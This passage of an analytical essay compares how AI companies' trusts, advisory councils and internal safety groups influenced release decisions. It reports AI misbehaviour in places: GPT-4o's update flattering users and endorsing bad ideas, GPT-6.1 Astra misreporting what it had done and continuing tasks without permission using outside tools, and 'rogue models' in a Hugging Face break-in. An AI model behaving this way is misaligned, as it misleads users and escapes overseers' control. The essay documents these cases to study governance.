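The trustees might still have affected how many organizations received Mythos, how long the restriction lasted, or how firmly managers held to it when customers complained. A dated plan from before the trustees gave their advice would show whether the company changed anything afterwards. If the company did, the case would be evidence against the idea that only alignment experts can make a release safer, since no alignment researcher had served on the trust since 2024.

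The trust's role in Anthropic's safety policy is partly documented and partly inferred. The company has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more dangerous models need, several times since 2023. Under the 2024 version, the board approved changes after consulting the trust. This shows that trustees had a chance to comment on later changes, but not what they said. They may have asked for stricter terms and got some of them, or they may have agreed that the old terms were impractical.

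The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's position on slowing AI development. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but would not slow development of its most advanced models unless the rest of the industry did too. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If any trustees wanted a slower pace, they have apparently not got it, but there is no public record that any of them asked for one.

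The trust has one regular opportunity to comment publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company against five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and closes with a commentary from the trust. The commentary shows what the trustees were willing to say publicly, but it is much weaker evidence of their influence, because they could approve of the company's progress whether they had changed many decisions or none. Criticism would be more informative, since trustees who named a decision they opposed could alert investors and regulators, as published dissents do in China. But Anthropic publishes the report, and a trustee with an urgent objection might not want to wait for the next one.

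### Whether the trust needs AI experts

Mowshowitz's criticism that the trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body would matter less if the trust's only job were to protect the company from shareholders. Trustees don't need to understand how a model is trained to notice that executives are breaking promises or hiding test results. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic emphasized independence from managers and investors and broad expertise, while Daniela Amodei praised his judgment. On this view, trustees must be independent themselves but can get technical advice from others.

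The bank studies give this reply some support, since expert directors did not reliably make banks safer and sometimes approved more risk. The case of the Columbia engineers also shows that expertise achieves little without power. An alignment researcher among the trustees would still have to persuade the others, and the trust would still have to act through the board.

However, the trustees' most important task is to choose directors, and for that they need some ability to recognize who understands the danger. So far the trust has elected four successful executives and no AI safety researcher. Strong independent advice to the board's safety committee would make this less of a problem, since two directors who run or have run large companies may not know which test is missing from a report. Outside reviewers could tell them, but only if the trustees know when to ask for a review and whom to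 choose. One trustee with Christiano's training might therefore be valuable even if she never cast a deciding vote.

Better appointments would do less to reduce the risk that the founders could overrule the trust. If the designated director supports management, even expert trustees who all agree may not get a majority on the board. Anthropic could reduce doubt about the trust's power by publishing the trust agreement, including the supermajority needed to change it. Defenders of the founders' power can reply that the founders also protect the company's mission, since their votes prevent investors from electing directors who care only about profit. Whether that makes a release safer depends on what the founders want when safety and profit conflict.

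The listing reduced some sources of pressure. After it, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, in shares without a general vote. Anthropic also raised about $117 billion after costs and had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, so it should be able to afford to delay a model. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, mostly for computing, and it will need a great deal of revenue to meet them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. No public case yet shows the trust opposing management when a delay would have been that costly.

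## AI councils and review groups that mainly advise

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who ignore them, but outside councils and most employee review groups can only advise managers. Companies have followed some of this advice and ignored the rest. The advisers' qualifications only partly explain which advice companies followed.

### Google's council and Axon's board

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its members included AI researchers, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google planned four meetings that year.

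More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Some critics also objected to the drone executive, since staff had protested against Google's work on military drones the year before. One member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google cancelled the council on April 4, before it had met.

The council gave no advice, so we can't tell whether outsiders would have changed a Google product. But its makeup did determine whether it survived. Experiments on groups suggest that a wide range of opinion can improve discussion, but many employees saw a seat as an honour that Google should not have given to James. A company that fears such a reaction can choose uncontroversial members, but they may rarely raise objections themselves.

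Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, kept its ethics board for much longer. In 2018 it appointed experts in AI, law, policing and civil rights to the board. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed.

In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. On June 2, just over a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far more ambitious plan to station Taser drones in schools. The board had not reviewed that use. Members who later resigned said in their statement that they had pleaded with the company to hold back, and the board publicly criticized the plan the day it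 was announced.

Smith announced on June 5 that Axon was pausing the project. Nine board members resigned at almost the same time, and his announcement mentioned that some were leaving. The vote alone had not stopped him. Public criticism and the resignations probably had more influence, but their effects are hard to separate, and many people outside the board had also attacked the plan. Axon also needed schools to want the drones, and the reaction gave it reason to doubt that they would.

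Once the members had resigned, they could not use resignation as leverage again. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon body cameras. The technology had improved since 2019, so the test doesn't prove that Axon disregarded the earlier advice. But the people who gave that advice were no longer advising Axon on whether the technology had improved enough.

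### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, gave its reviewers unusually broad powers. In 2016 it appointed nine unpaid public figures to examine its work for Britain's National Health Service. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, which also included a kidney specialist and Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The panel could question staff, commission its own studies with DeepMind's money, and publish a report every year.

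DeepMind's main health product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients at risk of sudden kidney damage. In 2017 the UK's data regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records for testing the app. That arrangement was made before the panel existed. The reviewers hired specialists to check the security of DeepMind's software, and in June 2018 they pressed the company to explain how it would make money from health care and how independent it was of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

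Five months later, Google announced that it would take over the Streams team. The panel ended because it had a British remit and Google was planning a global health business. The reviewers had identified the right problem, and had the expertise to understand it and the freedom to publish it, but they lost their role because of that same problem. Nobody had to dismiss a member or reject a recommendation. A contract requiring Google to keep the panel might have made a difference, but a tenth reviewer with more technical knowledge would not have.

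### ChatGPT's erotic mode

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. Hours later, without warning his employees, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. OpenAI had promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise on its product, research and policy decisions, but Altman announced one of the most sensitive of these before the council had properly begun its work.

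Several of the eight members study how technology affects children and teenagers. OpenAI described one member, Robert Ross, as a former pediatrician who had led a large health foundation. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that the council had no suicide prevention expert, even though a lawsuit had accused ChatGPT of becoming a teenager's "suicide coach".

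In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on the erotic mode, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", so the council raised the danger of suicide even though it had no specialist in suicide prevention. OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead.

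| Date | What happened to the erotic mode |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman announces it; OpenAI plans a December launch, then moves it to early 2026 |
| January 2026 | The council unanimously opposes it |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones it again but says it is still coming |
| Later in March 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports the council's opposition |
| March 25, 2026 | The *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI has shelved it indefinitely |
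| September 2026 | It has no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricts erotic content |

The September status comes from Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in a Brazilian newspaper.

OpenAI had strong technical reasons to delay adult mode. Its software for estimating users' ages at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. OpenAI replied that the software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Engineers also struggled to keep incest and bestiality out of the erotica that models wrote.

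OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to shelve erotic ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and suggests that their objection may have been decisive. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. It closed its video app, Sora, the same week and had just scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) quotes Gus Hurwitz, a technology law specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, who saw the retreat first as "simply a pure business decision". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed to rising public concern about children's safety and mental health.

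OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the council's vote, so the vote alone did not stop it. But the council probably influenced what OpenAI now says it must learn first. The company told the *Financial Times* that it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Attachment was one of the council's two main objections. Faulty age checks and filters would explain a delay for repairs, but not a study of attachment. Employees had raised similar worries, so the idea may also have come from them.

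The council's opposition became public after OpenAI said the feature was still coming and before the report that it was shelved. Staff and investors could then use the council's opposition to argue against the feature, though the business reasons were probably enough to shelve it anyway. A council of economists might have advised OpenAI differently in January, but in March the feature would still have had unreliable age checks and a small expected profit.

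### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The same members issue both binding rulings and advice, which makes the board a useful comparison even though it doesn't oversee the release of AI models. The members include law professors, journalists and former politicians. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then selected other members with the company. A trust that Meta funded pays for the board, and the trustees can't remove a member because of a ruling.

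Meta must follow the board's decisions on whether individual posts stay up or come down, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta may refuse, but it has to reply publicly, normally within 60 days.

Meta reports that it has carried out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, and no public refusal is known. By the board's own count in late 2025, Meta had fully or partly implemented about 75% of more than 300 recommendations. That is a high rate for advice, but it includes partial changes, and the board may avoid recommending what Meta would never accept. Some recommendations may also match what Meta already planned to do.

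In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board reviewed a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up because of its news value. The board ruled that Meta must remove it, and recommended that Meta suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. The same members made the ruling and the recommendation on the same day, using the same evidence, so the board's makeup can't explain why Meta followed only the ruling. The obvious explanation is that the board has no power over accounts, although suspending a head of government is also a bigger step than deleting one video.

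Meta's duty to reply covers only the cases and questions that reach the Oversight Board, and choosing different members would not change that. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than the board could review in years of individual rulings. The board later criticized Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its regular procedure.

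### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are safety leaders from different parts of the company, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives it a role in each release that might create a severe risk:

1. Staff test the model and send the group a report on its capabilities.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or asks for more research.
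3. Staff send a second report on the safeguards they propose.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and suggests better ones or different release conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms. When the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it, so adding a cautious member may have no effect unless that member persuades the chair. Leaders can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. The Safety and Security Committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

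These rules leave the group dependent on the people it advises, much like a Chinese director hoping for reappointment. Under the framework, members should also keep their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is reasonable when a small change would solve a problem, but it may discourage members from proposing a long delay.

The group has some protection against being quietly ignored. OpenAI promises to document its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. The group can also seek opinions from independent experts. OpenAI publishes some of its conclusions, such as its 2025 determination that the models o3 and o4-mini were below the "high" threshold for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks. But readers can't tell from these conclusions whether anyone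 in the group disagreed. OpenAI has not disclosed any case of its leaders rejecting the group's advice, but this is as ambiguous as the lack of pushback against its safety committee.

Some harms also fall outside the group's remit. The framework covers potentially catastrophic dangers, and OpenAI handles persuasion and emotional well-being through other policies. The group would therefore not normally have reviewed the erotic mode, however well its members understood psychology.

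The Hugging Face break-in raised doubts about how the framework works even within its scope. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that outside experts think the models involved may already have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's policy called for a pause in development. The group can order deeper tests of a model that seems close to the "critical" level, but no public record shows whether it did so before the attack.

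OpenAI did pause some training afterwards. It restarted a large training run on August 28, 2026, after setting new security requirements for such runs, and announced four days later that Astra had reached the critical level. Under the framework, the group should have judged whether safeguards were sufficient for a model that dangerous. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the group, so its role is as hard to trace as the Safety and Security Committee's.

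### The disputed reorganization of the Preparedness team

The group's advice can be only as good as the tests behind it, and OpenAI's Preparedness team did much of the work assessing catastrophic risks and designing protections against them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded this team at the end of July 2026, days after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. An update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) includes the company's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

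The two accounts agree that different leaders are now responsible for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The accounts disagree mainly about whether these people still form a team.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as integrating safety more closely with research and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Specialists who work beside the engineers may learn about a problem sooner, but they may also come to depend on the people whose work they check, as NASA's safety staff did. Constantin worried mainly that no single team would see all the risks together, although Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could both do so.

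Experienced people were leaving at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up a seven-person team Achiam had led, which was devoted to OpenAI's mission. In 2025, the newsletter Obsolete had reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who took over the Preparedness team the previous July, had stepped down and become an intern elsewhere in the company.

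None of this proves that OpenAI's safety reviews became weaker. OpenAI (2026) had said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and the company still used it for Astra. But frequent leadership changes make it harder to build the inside knowledge that may have helped long-serving bank directors limit risk, even if each new leader is well qualified.

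### Doubts about two models

OpenAI overrode some of its expert testers on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

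Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas and encouraging unfounded beliefs. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, and later wrote that the release had been a mistake. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and other measurements looked good.

Safety researchers at OpenAI had a similar experience when they suggested encouraging ChatGPT users in very long sessions to take a break. The suggestion followed a study of heavy users with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which some colleagues thought was too small and not rigorous enough. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the company did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

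In September 2026, OpenAI followed its researchers' advice on a much bigger decision. After internal tests, it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable successor to Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

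This is the clearest public example of employees' safety concerns stopping an OpenAI release. It happened two months after the company reorganized the Preparedness work, which suggests that some people could still object after the change.

Test results supported the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas the testers' concerns in 2025 rested on an impression and went against favourable numbers. OpenAI may also have kept its promise to take behaviour problems more seriously, or the Hugging Face break-in may have made its leaders more cautious. The decision may have been easier to make because customers could keep using the earlier Astra while the company worked on its next model. The public accounts don't show which of these explanations apply. They also don't name the Safety Advisory Group, although it probably had to consider the problem, because the framework treats honest and obedient behaviour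 as a safeguard when a model is dangerous.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice-president for responsibility, Helen King, have led a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led a second council on the risks of very advanced AI. When a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, the company draws up a plan, which one or more of its councils review.

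These leaders are expert and senior, so colleagues are likely to listen to them, but they also manage the business whose models they review. Google doesn't publish the councils' votes or any case in which one of them stopped a release. Google can also change the standards the councils apply. In February 2025, it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. A council that checks projects against the principles would reach a different answer about such projects after the change, even with the same members.

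DeepMind once expected more outside scrutiny. Google agreed to create an ethics board when it bought the company, but never published the board members' names.

Some other leading developers have disclosed even less. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not publicly described a standing review group comparable to OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. Meta's Oversight Board has no authority over the release of Meta's AI models. Any of these companies may have undisclosed groups, but outsiders can't assess their members or find out whether anyone listened to them.

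### Why companies followed some advice

| Advisers | Who chose them | Advice | First response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 council | Google | None | None | Cancelled before it met |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | No trial of Taser drones (8–4) | Announced a larger plan | Project paused; nine members resigned |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind | Clarify the business model and links to Alphabet | No lasting separation from Google | Google took over the team; panel ended |
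| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | No erotic mode (unanimous) | Planned to go ahead | Shelved two months later |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the co-chairs | Suspend Hun Sen's accounts | Refused in a public reply | No suspension |
| GPT-4o testers | OpenAI | The update felt wrong | Released it | Withdrawn within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra researchers | OpenAI | The model was less honest and overstepped its permission | Accepted | Not released |

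Nearly all these advisers were experts, so expertise doesn't explain why companies followed some advice and declined the rest. Unanimity also made little visible difference. Axon's board was split and OpenAI's council was unanimous, but both companies intended to proceed. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise approved aducanumab after none of its advisers voted in support of the evidence.

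Publicity has been more effective. After public outcries, Axon reversed course within three days of its announcement and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within three days of its release. OpenAI took longer to shelve the erotic mode, but did so soon after a newspaper reported the council's opposition. These cases exaggerate the importance of publicity, however, because outsiders mostly learn about advice when it leads to a public dispute.

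It is harder to tell whether resignations change decisions. At Axon, they coincided with public criticism, so their effect is hard to separate. OpenAI shelved the erotic mode without any reported resignation from its council. Three advisers resigned over the approval of aducanumab, but the approval stood. A resignation can draw attention to a decision, but it also removes the people most likely to object to the next one.

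A duty to reply makes a company's refusal visible at the time, though it does not force the company to agree, as Hun Sen's case shows. Under a rule like Meta's, OpenAI would have had to explain by about the end of March 2026 why it was rejecting its council's advice on the erotic mode. A shorter deadline, or a ban on launching before the reply, would suit AI releases better, since a company can release a model long before the 60 days are up. The rule would also need to cover major products that the company had not chosen to show the council.

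The low cost of changing course may explain these decisions as much as any of these procedures. Axon had not yet sold Taser drones to schools, investors expected little profit from the erotic mode, and OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o. None of these advisers is known to have persuaded a company to give up a product that was already making a lot of money.
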